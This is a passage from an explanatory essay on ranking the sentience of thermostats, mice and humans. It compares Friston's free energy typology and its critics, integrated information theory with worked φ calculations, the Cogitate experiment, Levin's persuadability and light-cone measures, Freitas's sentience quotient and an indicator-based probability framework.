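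The pairing is harder, because different strip records have to leave different traces on the inside, and an on/off switch loses too much. Suppose the switch is on and an open window exactly cancels the heater's warmth, holding the room at 19.5 °C for an hour on one day and at 20.5 °C for an hour on another. The switch stays on through both hours, because only a reading of 21 °C or more turns it off. The two strip records support different conclusions about the room, but the switch behaves the same way in both cases, so nobody could tell from it which conclusion is right. The switch is a much better guide to the heater, which copies it a minute later. So the ordinary thermostat fails because it loses information about the room. Friston's remark would lead one to look for the failure in information about the thermostat's own action, but it loses none of that.

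A small change to the hardware fixes this. A dial that copies the strip's reading replaces the switch, and the heater runs harder the further the dial is below the set point. Each strip reading now puts the dial in a different position, and an observer can pair that position with probabilities for the room and the heater. Radiator valves already work roughly this way, opening further as the room gets colder.

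Adding a wire that reports to the dial how hard the heater is running gives the controller more information, but action then reaches the inside directly, so the particle is no longer strange. If the modeller counts the wire as a second sensor, the particle is strange again, because action then reaches the inside through the senses.

| Controller | Action reaches the inside only through the senses? | Each sensory record leaves its own trace inside? | Strange? |
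|---|---|---|---|
| On/off switch | Yes | No | No |
| Dial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dial with status wire, counted as an internal connection | No | Yes | No |
| Dial with status wire, counted as a sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows describe the same device, but two competent people could classify it differently if they disagreed about a wire. Even what Stevens calls a nominal scale needs a test that gives competent people the same answer.

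If a radiator valve meets the definition, some other criterion must exclude thermostats from Friston's list. He says he is looking for "larger systems", by which he presumably means systems with many more internal states, arranged in layers. He can't mean physical size, since a wall thermostat is larger than a honeybee.

The time horizon may not be a better test, because a thermostat only reacts but can easily be made to look as if it plans. In the run tabulated earlier, the heating switched off at 21 °C and the room peaked at 22.5 °C. Lowering the switch-off reading to 19.5 °C would have lowered the peak to 21 °C. An engineer who changes only that number makes the thermostat stop heating early, as though it foresaw the warmth still to come.

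In *From Physics to Sentience*, a commentary on the path integrals paper, Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024) object that the paper uses "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. They want to distinguish systems driven by meaningful internal dynamics from systems that plan to reach goals they explicitly represent. The altered thermostat belongs at most in the first group, because its foresight is the engineer's.

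That leaves the depth of the model. In *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, Fields, Albarracin and colleagues (2025) treat anything that responds to its surroundings and acts on them as an agent, with a degree of agency that depends on how powerful its model is and how far through time the model extends. A thermostat would come out near zero on both, which seems right. But this is a difference of degree, and a "clear divide" between the thermostat and larger systems requires a threshold for depth, which neither the definition of a strange particle nor Friston's remarks in the interview provide.

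Fields and colleagues, who include Friston, also suggest, based on the free energy principle, that systems "experience" whatever their surroundings write on their boundaries. A thermostat would then experience the reading of its strip. The quotation marks are theirs, and they add that the principle does not directly describe what such experiences are like for the system. Still, the suggestion is hard to reconcile with a rule that excludes thermostats altogether.

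### The mouse

Friston and colleagues mention "molecules, mice, and men", but they don't assign the mouse to a kind. Two other papers place it by implication.

In *An exciting path ahead*, a friendly commentary, Pagnoni (2023) says that strange particles correspond to the category of sentient beings. Their models must include beliefs about the consequences of their own possible actions, which he argues requires a sense of self that extends through time. On this view, anyone who thinks mice are sentient would call them strange. However, the typology was supposed to let us infer sentience from a system's kind, and this reasoning goes the other way. Pagnoni also attributes more to strange particles than Sandved-Smith and Da Costa do, since they say a plain strange particle has no sense of agency.

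Fields and colleagues refer in passing to "paradigmatically conscious systems—including all organisms". That covers mice, but also bacteria and the small insects that Friston excludes a year later.

The definitions alone don't settle where the mouse belongs. It is large enough to meet the noise condition, but whether its wiring allows it to be strange depends on which states the modeller counts as active. A mouse's brain sends copies of its movement commands to areas that process sound, which helps it discount noises it makes itself. If the muscles are the active states, these copies travel from one internal state to another and the mouse can still be strange. If the neurons that issue the commands are the active states, they affect internal states directly and the mouse isn't strange. The status wire raised the same problem in a much simpler system. The copies also wouldn't distinguish mice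 from insects, since a singing cricket's nervous system uses a similar signal to damp its response to its own song.

A mouse is not a linear system, so the pairing between its internal paths and probabilities is an assumption. We therefore can't yet use the definitions to place the mouse with any confidence, although a ranking would be most useful for the mouse. The confidence people do have about where mice belong comes from other evidence, such as their behaviour and their similarity to us.

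### The human

Humans have the strongest claim to the metacognitive kind, since people have beliefs about their own beliefs and can report them. Albarracin (2024), in *Comment on “Path integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things”*, proposes deeply nested strange particles, in which slower inner models set the context for faster outer ones, as candidates for consciousness. She says that the paper's measures are not direct indicators of it. Her description of strangeness differs from the original definition, in which active states do not directly influence internal ones. She writes instead that internal states do not directly influence active ones, which would leave a creature without direct control over its limbs.

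Friston links subjective experience to the presence of others through what he calls an attribution problem. In his account, to be a subject is to have inferred "I did that" rather than "you did that".

Beliefs about one's own states can help in working out what one has caused. Suppose two people are leaning on a wobbly table, each jogs it equally often, and it has just moved. Judging from the movement alone, each is 50% likely to have caused it. But one of them can register when she is about to shift her weight. She is in this state before 90% of her own jogs and before only 10% of the other person's. If she was in it just now, the chance that she moved the table rises to 90%. A metacognitive particle can use this evidence, but a plain strange particle can't, because it has beliefs about the table and its own movements but none about whether it was about to move.

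This is a plausible account of what a sense of self might be for, but it works less well as a reason to put humans at the top of the scale. Mice also live among their own kind and hear squeaks that could be their own. Ants live among thousands of near-copies of themselves, while most octopuses are solitary, so if the presence of similar others were what mattered, ants would have a better claim to a sense of self than octopuses. Friston requires the system to model those others, which may well exclude ants, but then the ranking again depends on the depth of the model. Nor do we expect a castaway's experience to fade for lack of company. Friston's claim is more believable as an explanation of why such models evolve or develop.

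Knowing that a person is metacognitive may not tell us much about their inner life. Fields and colleagues describe a system that plans by calculating expected free energy and has a metacognitive controller that allocates its attention and energy. They think it would have no imaginative experience, such as inner speech, mental pictures or imagined movements. It would experience its own behaviour as someone might who has complete aphantasia and cannot form mental images in any of the senses. To add imaginative experience, they give the system internal boundaries, or "inner screens", on which one part can write for another. People vary a great deal in imaginative experience, so two humans could both be metacognitive and still differ in something that many would consider central to consciousness.

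### What "as if" means

In the abstract of the published paper, Friston and colleagues write cautiously that strange kinds "may be apt for describing sentient behaviour". Whether a description is apt depends partly on who gives it. They accept this, remarking that sentience is strong or weak depending on who is modelling whom. A plumber who explains a thermostat by its circuit does not need to ascribe beliefs to it, but McCarthy ascribed three.

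In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston argues that the phrase "as if", which runs through this literature, marks a mathematical equivalence, though it can sound like an admission that the inference isn't real. He is answering the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, who argues in *The Idealized Mind* that brains perform probabilistic inference only in an idealised picture of them. Friston compares this to describing the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. The description is exact at the scale an astronomer uses, but someone who wants to land there also needs to know about the craters. In the same way, he says, one can describe the activity of large populations of neurons exactly as inference. He allows that some familiar models of the brain depend on further approximations.

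The comparison with the moon is good, but it also supports an objection. A ball of ice with the moon's mass, position and velocity would fit the same description, because the description leaves out what the moon is made of. An exact description of a brain as inference could likewise leave out whatever determines whether the brain feels anything.

The other reason for the phrase is that a particle's blanket hides its internal states. In *On Bayesian mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) go further and hold that, unless someone breaks the blanket, there is no meaningful way to distinguish a system that performs approximate inference from one that only looks as if it does.

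Opening a thermostat's case breaks its blanket and exposes a switch whose rule is already known. This would not settle whether the thermostat really infers the temperature, because the two sides agree about every part of the mechanism but disagree about how much the word "infer" should require. This suggests that the difficulty is at least partly conceptual, and that better access to the inside of a mouse would not remove all of it.

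Ramstead and colleagues write that conclusive statements about the difference between conscious and non-conscious systems, or between living and non-living ones, "should be regarded as *impossible* in the framework suggested here", which fits badly with Friston's "clear divides". Their framework covers people and, on a suitable timescale, stones. They attribute a weak coherence and a kind of "monitoring" of internal states even to rocks. Friston co-wrote the paper, as did several others who wrote the path integrals paper.

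The two positions may be compatible. The free energy principle applies to everything with a boundary, so it can't separate conscious things from the rest. Friston's divides concern the particular models an observer would need to describe a thing, and these do differ between a stone and a person. But using those differences to decide what is conscious requires a further claim, that models of a certain kind go with experience, and that claim needs its own support.

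Ramstead and colleagues don't see the lack of a principled line between cognitive systems and others as a flaw. They argue that insisting on one amounts to believing in something like an *élan vital*, the special life force that some biologists once thought separated living matter from dead. This goes too far. We can explain why stomachs digest and stones don't by describing what digestion involves, without appealing to a special force. Someone can likewise think that cognition is entirely physical and still expect it to require an organisation that stones lack.

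Sheikhbahaee and colleagues make the same point from the perspective of consciousness research. They note that the path integrals paper alludes to consciousness, quoting the physicists Werner Heisenberg and David Bohm, but never clarifies how consciousness relates to its notion of sentience. They grant that a system which maintains itself could be sentient in a thin sense, because its persistence gives the information it receives a kind of value. But they argue that calling such a system conscious would make the word useless. In their view, conscious brains refer to themselves, but self-reference is not enough to make a system conscious. They would start with systems known to have experiences and work outwards. They also worry that "as if" might seem to explain away the values of beings that really have experiences.

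The observer's timescale matters as well as their vocabulary. Albarracin points out that a particle's properties depend on the timescale, so something inert at one timescale may show fluctuations at another. The heating loop, for example, repeats every 27 minutes, so someone who read the four values once every 27 minutes would see the same numbers each time and might conclude that nothing in the room ever changed.

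The placement is still not arbitrary. Once people agree on the variables, which of them are sensory or active, and a timescale, whether the heater directly affects the switch is a matter of fact. But they have to make those choices themselves, because the mathematics of the typology doesn't determine them.

### Boundaries in models and boundaries in the world

The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more general version of this objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a tool for reasoning with networks of probabilities. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. If the variable is whether a patient has flu, the blanket could include recent contact with infected people (a cause), a cough (an effect), and smoking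 (another cause of coughs). Once a doctor knows the whole blanket, nothing else in the network changes the estimate of whether the patient has flu.

Bruineberg and colleagues call this a Pearl blanket. It is part of a model, and the cough isn't a physical boundary around the flu. What they call a Friston blanket is meant to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't justify claims about Friston blankets. If a scientist uses a model containing a blanket to draw conclusions about an animal, that doesn't show that the animal has such a blanket or draws conclusions about the world from behind it. Those claims need further philosophical assumptions, which users of Friston blankets have tended not to state.

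Where a thermostat's boundary lies can depend on the model. In the four-variable version, the strip is the sensory state and the room is outside. A modeller might instead leave out the strip and let the room's temperature affect the switch directly. The room then becomes the sensory state and the weather becomes the outside. The device is the same, but its boundary now includes the air in the room.

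Ramstead and colleagues reply that the objection conflates two levels of modelling. The free energy principle is a scientist's map of a part of the territory that itself behaves as if it were a map, because its internal states track what is outside. On this view, it is consistent to say both that scientists model a mouse and that the mouse models its surroundings.

That answers the charge of mistaking the map for the territory. It helps less with deciding where the boundary goes, because the reply starts from a system that someone has already divided into inside, outside and blanket. Ramstead and colleagues also offer a way to rely less on blankets. A modeller can list the constraints that make a thing what it is, instead of drawing a boundary, and then adopt the probability distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond them (the maximum entropy distribution). For the heating loop,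 one constraint might be the average temperature of the room, while a mouse would need a very long list. Ramstead and colleagues say that this avoids at least some of the philosophical worries about blankets, but concede that it is generally difficult to specify all the variables on which a thing's existence depends.

### How many systems qualify?

Another criticism accepts the boundaries but disputes the mathematics. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai examined the original derivation and some later versions in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021). They found that different papers defined the Markov blanket in ways that were not equivalent, and that important steps in rewriting the equations of motion needed unstated assumptions. They also gave counterexamples to the original free energy lemma, which was supposed to show that the internal states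 of any system with a blanket look as if they perform inference. Even where the lemma held, they did not think it justified talk of inference. They added that these problems do not show that the general idea is worthless.

Two pen-friends who have no contact except by letter illustrate one of the gaps. The letters form a causal boundary between them. Suppose an observer reads only the two letters now in the post. Knowing one friend's mood may still help the observer predict the other's, because both friends remember earlier letters. The early versions of the theory needed the two sides of a boundary to be statistically independent given the boundary's present state, and a lack of direct influence doesn't guarantee that.

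Friston, Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in the same year, in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They said the criticism addressed an early formulation, discussed which forms of circulating flow between the parts of a system are compatible with a blanket, and distinguished exact from approximate inference. Their reply repaired the argument by making its conditions explicit, which raised the question of how many systems meet them.

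Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge and colleagues examined that question in *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022), using about the simplest systems to which the theory could apply. The parts of these systems influence one another weakly and in proportion to their states, with added noise. Even in these systems, the conditions on blankets and circulating flows held only in a very narrow range of cases. Roughly, a system and its surroundings had to influence each other symmetrically, which living things seldom do. The heating loop doesn't meet this requirement either, since the room moves the strip without being affected by it.

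Their other objection is that the theory linked each state of the blanket to an average internal state, and then treated the movement of that average as the average movement of the internal states. The two can be very different. For example, the average age of the pupils at a school hardly changes from one year to the next, although every pupil gets a year older. Aguilera and colleagues showed that the two generally differ even in their simple systems, because how a system moves next depends on its history of interactions, and averaging over every case with the same blanket state discards that history.

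The path-based version of the theory, which underlies the typology, avoids much of this. Someone who has read the friends' entire correspondence learns nothing more about one friend from the other's mood, unless the two share a source of news. Independence is therefore much easier to obtain given the whole path of the blanket than given its present state. The averages also cause less trouble, because the theory now attaches beliefs to the most likely path, which an actual system could follow. In their later reply to commentators, *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics*, Aguilera and colleagues distinguish several technical theories that share the same broad aims, and say that their article addressed one of them.

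The critics' strongest mathematical results don't carry over directly to inert, active, conservative and strange particles. But nearly everything with the right wiring can meet the reformulated condition, so meeting it tells us little about a system. Ramstead and colleagues ask whether the principle loses explanatory power by being "vacuously true for all sorts of particles", and answer that the vacuousness is a consequence of its generality, which they regard as an advantage. It may be one for a general physics, but a ranking of sentience has to get its information from the extra conditions, such as strangeness and nesting. Bruineberg's question about who draws the boundary applies to paths as much as to states.

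The commentators disagree about how well the new version suits living things. Pagnoni welcomes that it doesn't require a steady state. Critics of the earlier theory had pointed out that organisms can change drastically in structure and function and remain the same individual, as when a caterpillar becomes a moth. Sheikhbahaee and colleagues note that the paper still assumes that the rule governing a system's flow stays the same over some "relevant" interval, without specifying which intervals are relevant or how much change would matter. This matters little for a thermostat, whose rule stays the same until someone adjusts it. A mouse's responses change as it learns, so a modeller must either choose an interval short enough to ignore the learning or treat the learning as another slowly changing state of the mouse.

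## How do integrated information theory and other general scales rank them?

The free energy typology leaves modellers to decide where a system's boundary runs. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, sets the boundary by a rule that only the most integrated of all overlapping sets of parts counts. IIT also starts from felt experience, whereas the free energy principle starts from things that persist. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) proposes a mathematical link between the principle and an earlier version of IIT, but the two theories still treat a thermostat very differently.

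### From experience to Φ

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version. They start from the fact that experience exists, which they regard as impossible to doubt. They then list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has, and turn each into a requirement for a physical system:

| Property of experience | Requirement for a physical system |
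|---|---|
| Intrinsicality: it exists for whoever has it | Its parts must affect one another, and not only things outside |
| Information: it is this experience and no other | Its present state must pick out a specific past and future state |
| Integration: it is a whole | Cutting it into parts must destroy some of its causal power |
| Exclusion: it includes this much and no more | Of all overlapping sets of parts, only the most integrated counts |
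| Composition: it has a structure | Groups of parts within it must have causes and effects of their own |

The right-hand column doesn't follow logically from the left. Albantakis and colleagues call each step from left to right an "inference to a good explanation", so someone could accept all five properties of experience and still reject the theory. In a broadly sympathetic review, *Integrated information theory* (2026), Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues think that exclusion is the only one of the five properties that isn't obvious from introspection.

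The list doesn't include pleasure or pain. Albantakis and colleagues considered mood but left it out because an experience without mood is conceivable. If the theory is right, a high score is a sign of felt experience, but it doesn't show that anything feels good or bad to the system.

IIT has two main numbers, both called phi. System integrated information, φₛ, measures how far a set of parts forms a single whole, and so determines which set qualifies as what the theory calls a complex. Φ sums up the internal structure of the complex and is supposed to correspond to the quantity of consciousness.

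### A loop and a chain

A very small example shows how φₛ works in IIT 4.0. Take two units, A and B, each either on or off. In the loop, A takes on B's previous state at every step, and B takes on A's. If both are on now, both will certainly be on at the next step. Someone who knew the rule but not the present state would give that outcome only a 25% chance, because the theory treats all four starting states as equally likely. The present state therefore has an intrinsic information about the next one of

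$$1 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{0.25} = 2 \text{ ibits}$$

An ibit, or intrinsic bit, is an ordinary bit weighted by the probability of the outcome, which is 1 here. Working backwards from the current state gives the same answer, because only on–on leads to on–on.

The next step is to cut connections and feed in coin tosses instead. With p as the probability of the outcome in the intact system, the loss from a cut is

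$$\varphi = p \, \log_2 \frac{p}{p_{\text{cut}}}$$

Cutting both connections lowers the chance of on–on from 1 to 0.25, a loss of 2 ibits. Cutting only one lowers it to 0.5, a loss of 1 ibit. IIT measures a system's integration at its weakest point, which is the cut with the smallest loss relative to the maximum possible loss for that cut. Here the maximum is 1 ibit per connection cut, so the two cuts tie at a ratio of 1. Ties are resolved by taking the larger loss, so the loop's φₛ is 2 ibits.

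In the chain, B still copies A, but a coin toss sets A regardless of B. If both are on, B will certainly be on next and A has an even chance of being on, so the probability of on–on is 0.5. The intrinsic information is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 ibits, so the chain has some causal power over itself. But cutting the connection from B to A leaves the probability at 0.5, because A didn't depend on B anyway. The logarithm of 0.5/0.5 is zero, so φₛ is zero.

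The same goes for a chain of a million units, or any system in which some part can't influence another, even indirectly. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023), which introduced this definition of φₛ, argues that something belongs to a system only if it both affects the rest and responds to it. Noise also counts against a system. In one of the paper's examples, four reliable units have 4 ibits of intrinsic information, but the figure drops to 1.95 if one of them does the expected thing only 60% of the time.

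The loop also shows that φₛ isn't strictly a dynamical signature, because it depends on what the system would do from every possible state, including states it never enters. Once both units are on, they stay on, so a recording shows two flat lines. Two unconnected units, each stuck on, would produce the same recording but score zero as a pair. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to switch one unit off and see whether the other follows.

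Calculating Φ takes one more stage. In the loop, A and B, taken separately, each have a cause and an effect in the other. IIT calls each of these cause-effect pairs a distinction. Relations are the overlaps between the distinctions' causes and effects. Φ is the total integrated information of the distinctions and relations.

### The thermostat and the air around it

A thermostat, at least when drawn as a diagram, scores zero because it is a one-way chain. The strip affects the switch and the switch affects the heater, but inside the device the heater does not affect the strip. A photodiode wired to a lamp is a shorter one-way chain, so it also scores zero.

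The heater does affect the strip by way of the room, though, and if the room counts as a part, the chain closes into a ring. Suppose that room, strip, switch and heater have two states each, and that each copies the one before it, except for the switch, which does the opposite of the strip. By the formulas above, this ring has a φₛ of 2 ibits and every smaller set of its parts scores zero. The complex is then the heating system together with the air in the room, which is an odd place to look for an experience. (The fuller model used earlier is harder to score. Its room retains heat and its switch can hold its position, and a unit that influences its own next state may have some integrated information by itself.)

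This nearly reverses the free energy classification. A thermostat has the wiring of a strange particle because it has no link from heater to switch, but that missing link also makes it a chain. Adding an internal status wire from the heater would rule out strangeness, but it would help in IIT because it would create a loop inside the device.

A real thermostat, unlike a diagram of one, consists of atoms that act on one another in both directions, and IIT is supposed to apply to them too. Barrett and colleagues explain that, under IIT, substrates of consciousness fill all of space without overlapping. Most have so little content that Tononi and others call them "ontological dust". On this view, a thermostat would probably be a collection of this dust, with no experience of its own as a thermostat. Barrett and colleagues suggest that anyone uncomfortable with this could call the dust "proto-consciousness"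 and keep the word "consciousness" for complex cases.

### Why a brain has no score

According to Barrett and colleagues, Φ has no defined value for a brain, and nobody has computed it for any real physical system. Brains are also too big for the calculation, but the lack of a defined value is the main problem.

The formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present one, and some descriptions of a system don't supply it. In the heating loop, a room at 20 °C may be about to warm or cool, so someone who recorded only its temperature would need to know its history to predict what came next. Including the other three quantities solves the problem for the heating loop. But IIT requires a search through every way of dividing a system into parts, states and time steps, and some of these divisions will always leave out something needed to predict the next state. The usual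 ways of modelling brains leave things out too. IIT also has to treat all possible states as equally likely, which is difficult for quantities such as a neuron's voltage that vary continuously without definite limits.

Researchers therefore use proxies for Φ, such as the perturbational complexity index. Barrett and colleagues object to calling these approximations, because an approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the error. They compare using the proxies to using a country's GDP as a guide to its standard of living. This comparison may overstate how reliable the proxies are, since in simple simulations different proxies for Φ have often moved in opposite directions under the same change.

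The remaining arguments come from anatomy. Supporters of IIT think the main complex in a human brain is probably towards the back of the cortex. Because a mouse's cortex is also full of two-way connections, these supporters would presumably give mice a substantial Φ, though perhaps smaller than ours. This is a reasonable guess, but no calculation supports it. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests in monkeys and mice, which could at least show whether the theory's claims about brains hold beyond humans.

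### The conscious grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the best-known objection to IIT in a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*. He argued that very simple systems can have a far higher Φ than a brain. One of his examples was a circuit that decodes Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors on scratched CDs. In a follow-up, *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he wrote that IIT apparently implies that such a circuit, if large enough, would be vastly more conscious than we are.

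A plain grid of logic gates, each connected to its nearest neighbours, causes the same problem. Its Φ grows without limit as the grid gets bigger, even if every gate is off. Any unbroken patch of the grid contributes to Φ, because dividing it means cutting a connection. A row of 10 gates contains 55 unbroken stretches, a row of 100 contains 5,050, and a grid contains many more patches.

Tononi accepted that the grid is conscious in a 14-page reply, "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider ...". Someone who looks at a blank wall experiences space, in which every spot is next to others and inside larger regions. Tononi and a colleague later argued that the patches of a grid overlap exactly as regions of seen space do, and that a grid-like network of neurons could therefore explain why space feels extended.

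Aaronson, in *Integrated Information Theory*, answered that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall does not. He also accused Tononi of using intuition selectively. Supporters count IIT's low score for the cerebellum, which most people assume is unconscious, in the theory's favour, but Tononi told Aaronson not to trust a similar assumption about grids. Aaronson has a point, but the two cases differ because people who lose much of their cerebellum remain conscious, and nobody has that kind of evidence about grids.

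One of the responses in Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* raises the question of what an "amount" of consciousness could mean here. Surely nobody thinks the grid has ten times as many experiences as a person, or hears sounds ten times as loud.

Barrett and colleagues respond to this problem by suggesting that a system be described by several quantities, rather than treating a high Φ as simply more consciousness. These include its average Φ over time, how much the contents of its experience vary, and how complex their structure is. An inactive grid would score highly only on the first. It would experience an empty space, without even a sense of time, and would have no further experience until some gate changed state. Chalmers asks whether a thermostat in a constant state would experience anything, and this account suggests that it would have at most one experience.

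With several quantities, a grid can score higher than a mouse on one and lower on the others, so its high score is less of a problem for IIT. But IIT then no longer provides a single ranking. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that any set of quantities from the theory could capture a sense of self or the capacity to suffer.

### The Cogitate experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tests IIT directly against one of its main rivals, global neuronal workspace theory. The rival theory holds that people become conscious of something when information about it suddenly spreads, or "ignites", across a network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. In the project, known as Cogitate, supporters of both theories agreed in advance on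 the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few targets. The team scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102 with magnetoencephalography, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of the other 34, who were patients.

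The results fit IIT's prediction about where the brain carries information about what people see. Using data from electrodes towards the back of the brain, a computer could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy and could also identify which way a face was turned. With data from prefrontal electrodes, it could distinguish faces from objects with about 70% accuracy but couldn't identify which way a face was turned, which was a setback for workspace theory. However, this was a weak test of IIT because the preregistered plan didn't treat the prediction as critical to the theory.

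The results on timing were more mixed. Supporters of IIT expected activity at the back of the brain to last as long as the image did. Only 25 of 657 electrodes there showed this pattern, but information about the type of image did persist. Information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, contrary to the prediction. The results were worse for workspace theory, whose supporters expected a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both.

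IIT's clearest failure was its prediction about connections between brain areas. Its supporters had predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronised at high frequencies with areas specialised for faces or objects for as long as the image was visible. The team found only brief synchrony at low frequencies. They also failed to find workspace theory's predicted link to the prefrontal cortex using the measure chosen in advance, although they did find it using a second measure.

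Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the results challenge key claims of both theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that they declined to choose between the two.

We can learn little from the experiment about how to rank thermostats, mice and humans. The mathematics of both theories was hard to test directly, so the team tested predictions about where and when the brain should be active. A supporter of IIT could drop the prediction about synchrony and keep Φ. The participants were also all awake humans looking at clearly visible images, so the results can't show whether systems with less integrated information feel less.

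### Persuasion and the reach of goals

The biologist Michael Levin ranks systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. The "axis of persuadability" in his *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) runs from things that someone has to micromanage by brute force to things that respond to rational argument. A clockmaker has to alter a clock's mechanism to change what it does, but anyone can change a thermostat's behaviour by turning the dial. Further along, a mouse can revise its own goals from experience, so a trainer needs only to supply punishments or rewards such as food. A person may also change their mind in response to a good argument.

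Persuadability puts the three systems in the expected order, and people can test this by trying to persuade each one. But the order can change with the behaviour. *Ensoul* (2023), which builds on Levin's work, recommends defining persuadability separately for each goal. For example, an argument might change where someone eats lunch but won't stop a sneeze. Chatbots also respond to arguments, which puts them near humans on this scale whether or not they feel anything.

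Levin's other measure is the "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with sugar. A bacterium tracks the sugar concentration around it, while a human can buy sugar for a cake or work to stabilise world food prices over the next century, well beyond their own lifetime. At the lowest level, goals are set points like a thermostat's.

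Ranking systems by the size of their light cones alone gives some strange results. The heating controller of an office tower may regulate thirty floors on a schedule that runs to the end of next year, which is probably further ahead than any mouse plans. Levin's supporters could reply that, as *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* says, the light cone has dimensions beyond space and time. But then someone has to decide how to weigh the dimensions against each other.

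Neither of Levin's measures detects felt experience. In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, Rouleau and Levin (2023) accept that nobody can measure sentience directly, even in other people, and that we infer it from behaviour or from brain activity that accompanies people's reports. They think a "continuum of mindedness" may be more accurate than sharp categories, and that even single cells might have some form of experience. They also warn that no measurement can confirm a ranking of species based on similarity to humans.

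### Bits per second per kilogram

The sentience quotient is the simplest of these scales. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, an article for a science fiction magazine, wanted a number that would apply to any intelligence in the universe. He divided the rate at which a brain processes information, I, in bits per second, by its mass, M, in kilograms, and took the logarithm:

$$SQ = \log_{10} \frac{I}{M}$$

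A human neuron weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ kg and, by his figures, handles at least 1,000 bits per second, so the ratio is about 10¹³ and the quotient is +13. The scale runs from −70, for a neuron that has the mass of the universe and processes one bit in the universe's whole history, to +50, a limit he took from quantum mechanics. A Venus flytrap scores about +1, other plants about −2, and an Apple II computer +5.

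Freitas gives no figure for a thermostat, but a 100-gram switch that makes one yes-or-no decision a minute would have a sentience quotient of about −1, above most plants.

Freitas's scale can't separate a mouse from a human, and it does little to separate either from a bee. Because the formula divides by mass, a brain with a thousand times as many of the same neurons gets the same score. Freitas notes that insects and mammals all fall within a few points of humans. A machine built from superconducting switches would score +23, ten points above any person.

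Freitas, who invented the sentience quotient, said that it measures only the maximum potential of a brain, and that a badly organised brain with a high score could be very stupid. His book *Xenology* describes animals of ten million years ago as having quotients of around 10 but no consciousness. So he didn't use the quotient to measure sentience in the sense of felt experience.

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, thinks sentience comes in degrees, but he argues that for any simple measure of it, someone can always build a trivial system that scores well without seeming sentient. The superconducting machine and the grid of logic gates are examples. He proposes using many measures at once to address this problem.

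### Probabilities instead of amounts

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly that approach, mainly to assess AI systems. It sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as decisive: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure (where IIT belongs), the organisation of a living body, or the relation between the body and its surroundings. It lists indicators for each level, 37 in all. A user states how much credence to give each level, and a statistical model combines these credences with the indicators to estimate the probability that a system can be conscious.

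A thermostat has 2 of the 37 indicators and gets a probability of 0.000. This result isn't independent evidence about thermostats, because Chandaria and colleagues used a thermostat and a human to check that the model gave sensible answers, and a high score for the thermostat would have given them reason to distrust it. The model's results are much less definite for systems people disagree about. For current language models, the probability ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the credences and on how the user reads the evidence.

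Unlike Φ or a sentience quotient, the number also orders the three systems by how strong the case for their consciousness is, not by how conscious they are. A 70% chance of rain doesn't mean the rain will be 70% as heavy as it could be. Likewise, if the model gave a mouse 0.7 and a human 0.99, we should be less sure that the mouse is conscious, but it might still feel pain as intensely as we do.

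In the table, "unfilled" marks places where there is no published value.

| Scale | What it measures | Thermostat | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information (φₛ and Φ) | How far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts | Zero as a diagram without the room; unfilled for a real device | Unfilled; Φ is undefined for brains | Unfilled; Φ is undefined for brains |
| Axis of persuadability | What it takes to change a system's behaviour | Resetting the dial | Rewards and punishments | Rational argument |
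| Cognitive light cone | The size of the largest goal a system can pursue | A set point | Unfilled | Goals that outlast a lifetime |
| Sentience quotient | Information processed per second per kilogram, as a logarithm | Unfilled; about −1 on the estimate above | Within a few points of +13; exact value unfilled | +13 |
| Indicator framework | The probability that a system can be conscious | 0.000 | Unfilled | High enough to pass the check |

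## What do measures of brain dynamics show, and do they carry over to other systems?

Φ has no defined value for a brain, but it inspired the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which doctors can obtain from a patient who cannot speak or move. PCI measures how varied and widespread the brain's response is to a magnetic or electrical pulse. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced it. Other researchers look for signs of consciousness in undisturbed brains by measuring how well a recording compresses, how different it looks when played backwards, or how near the activity is to a boundary between order and chaos.

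### From a pulse to a number

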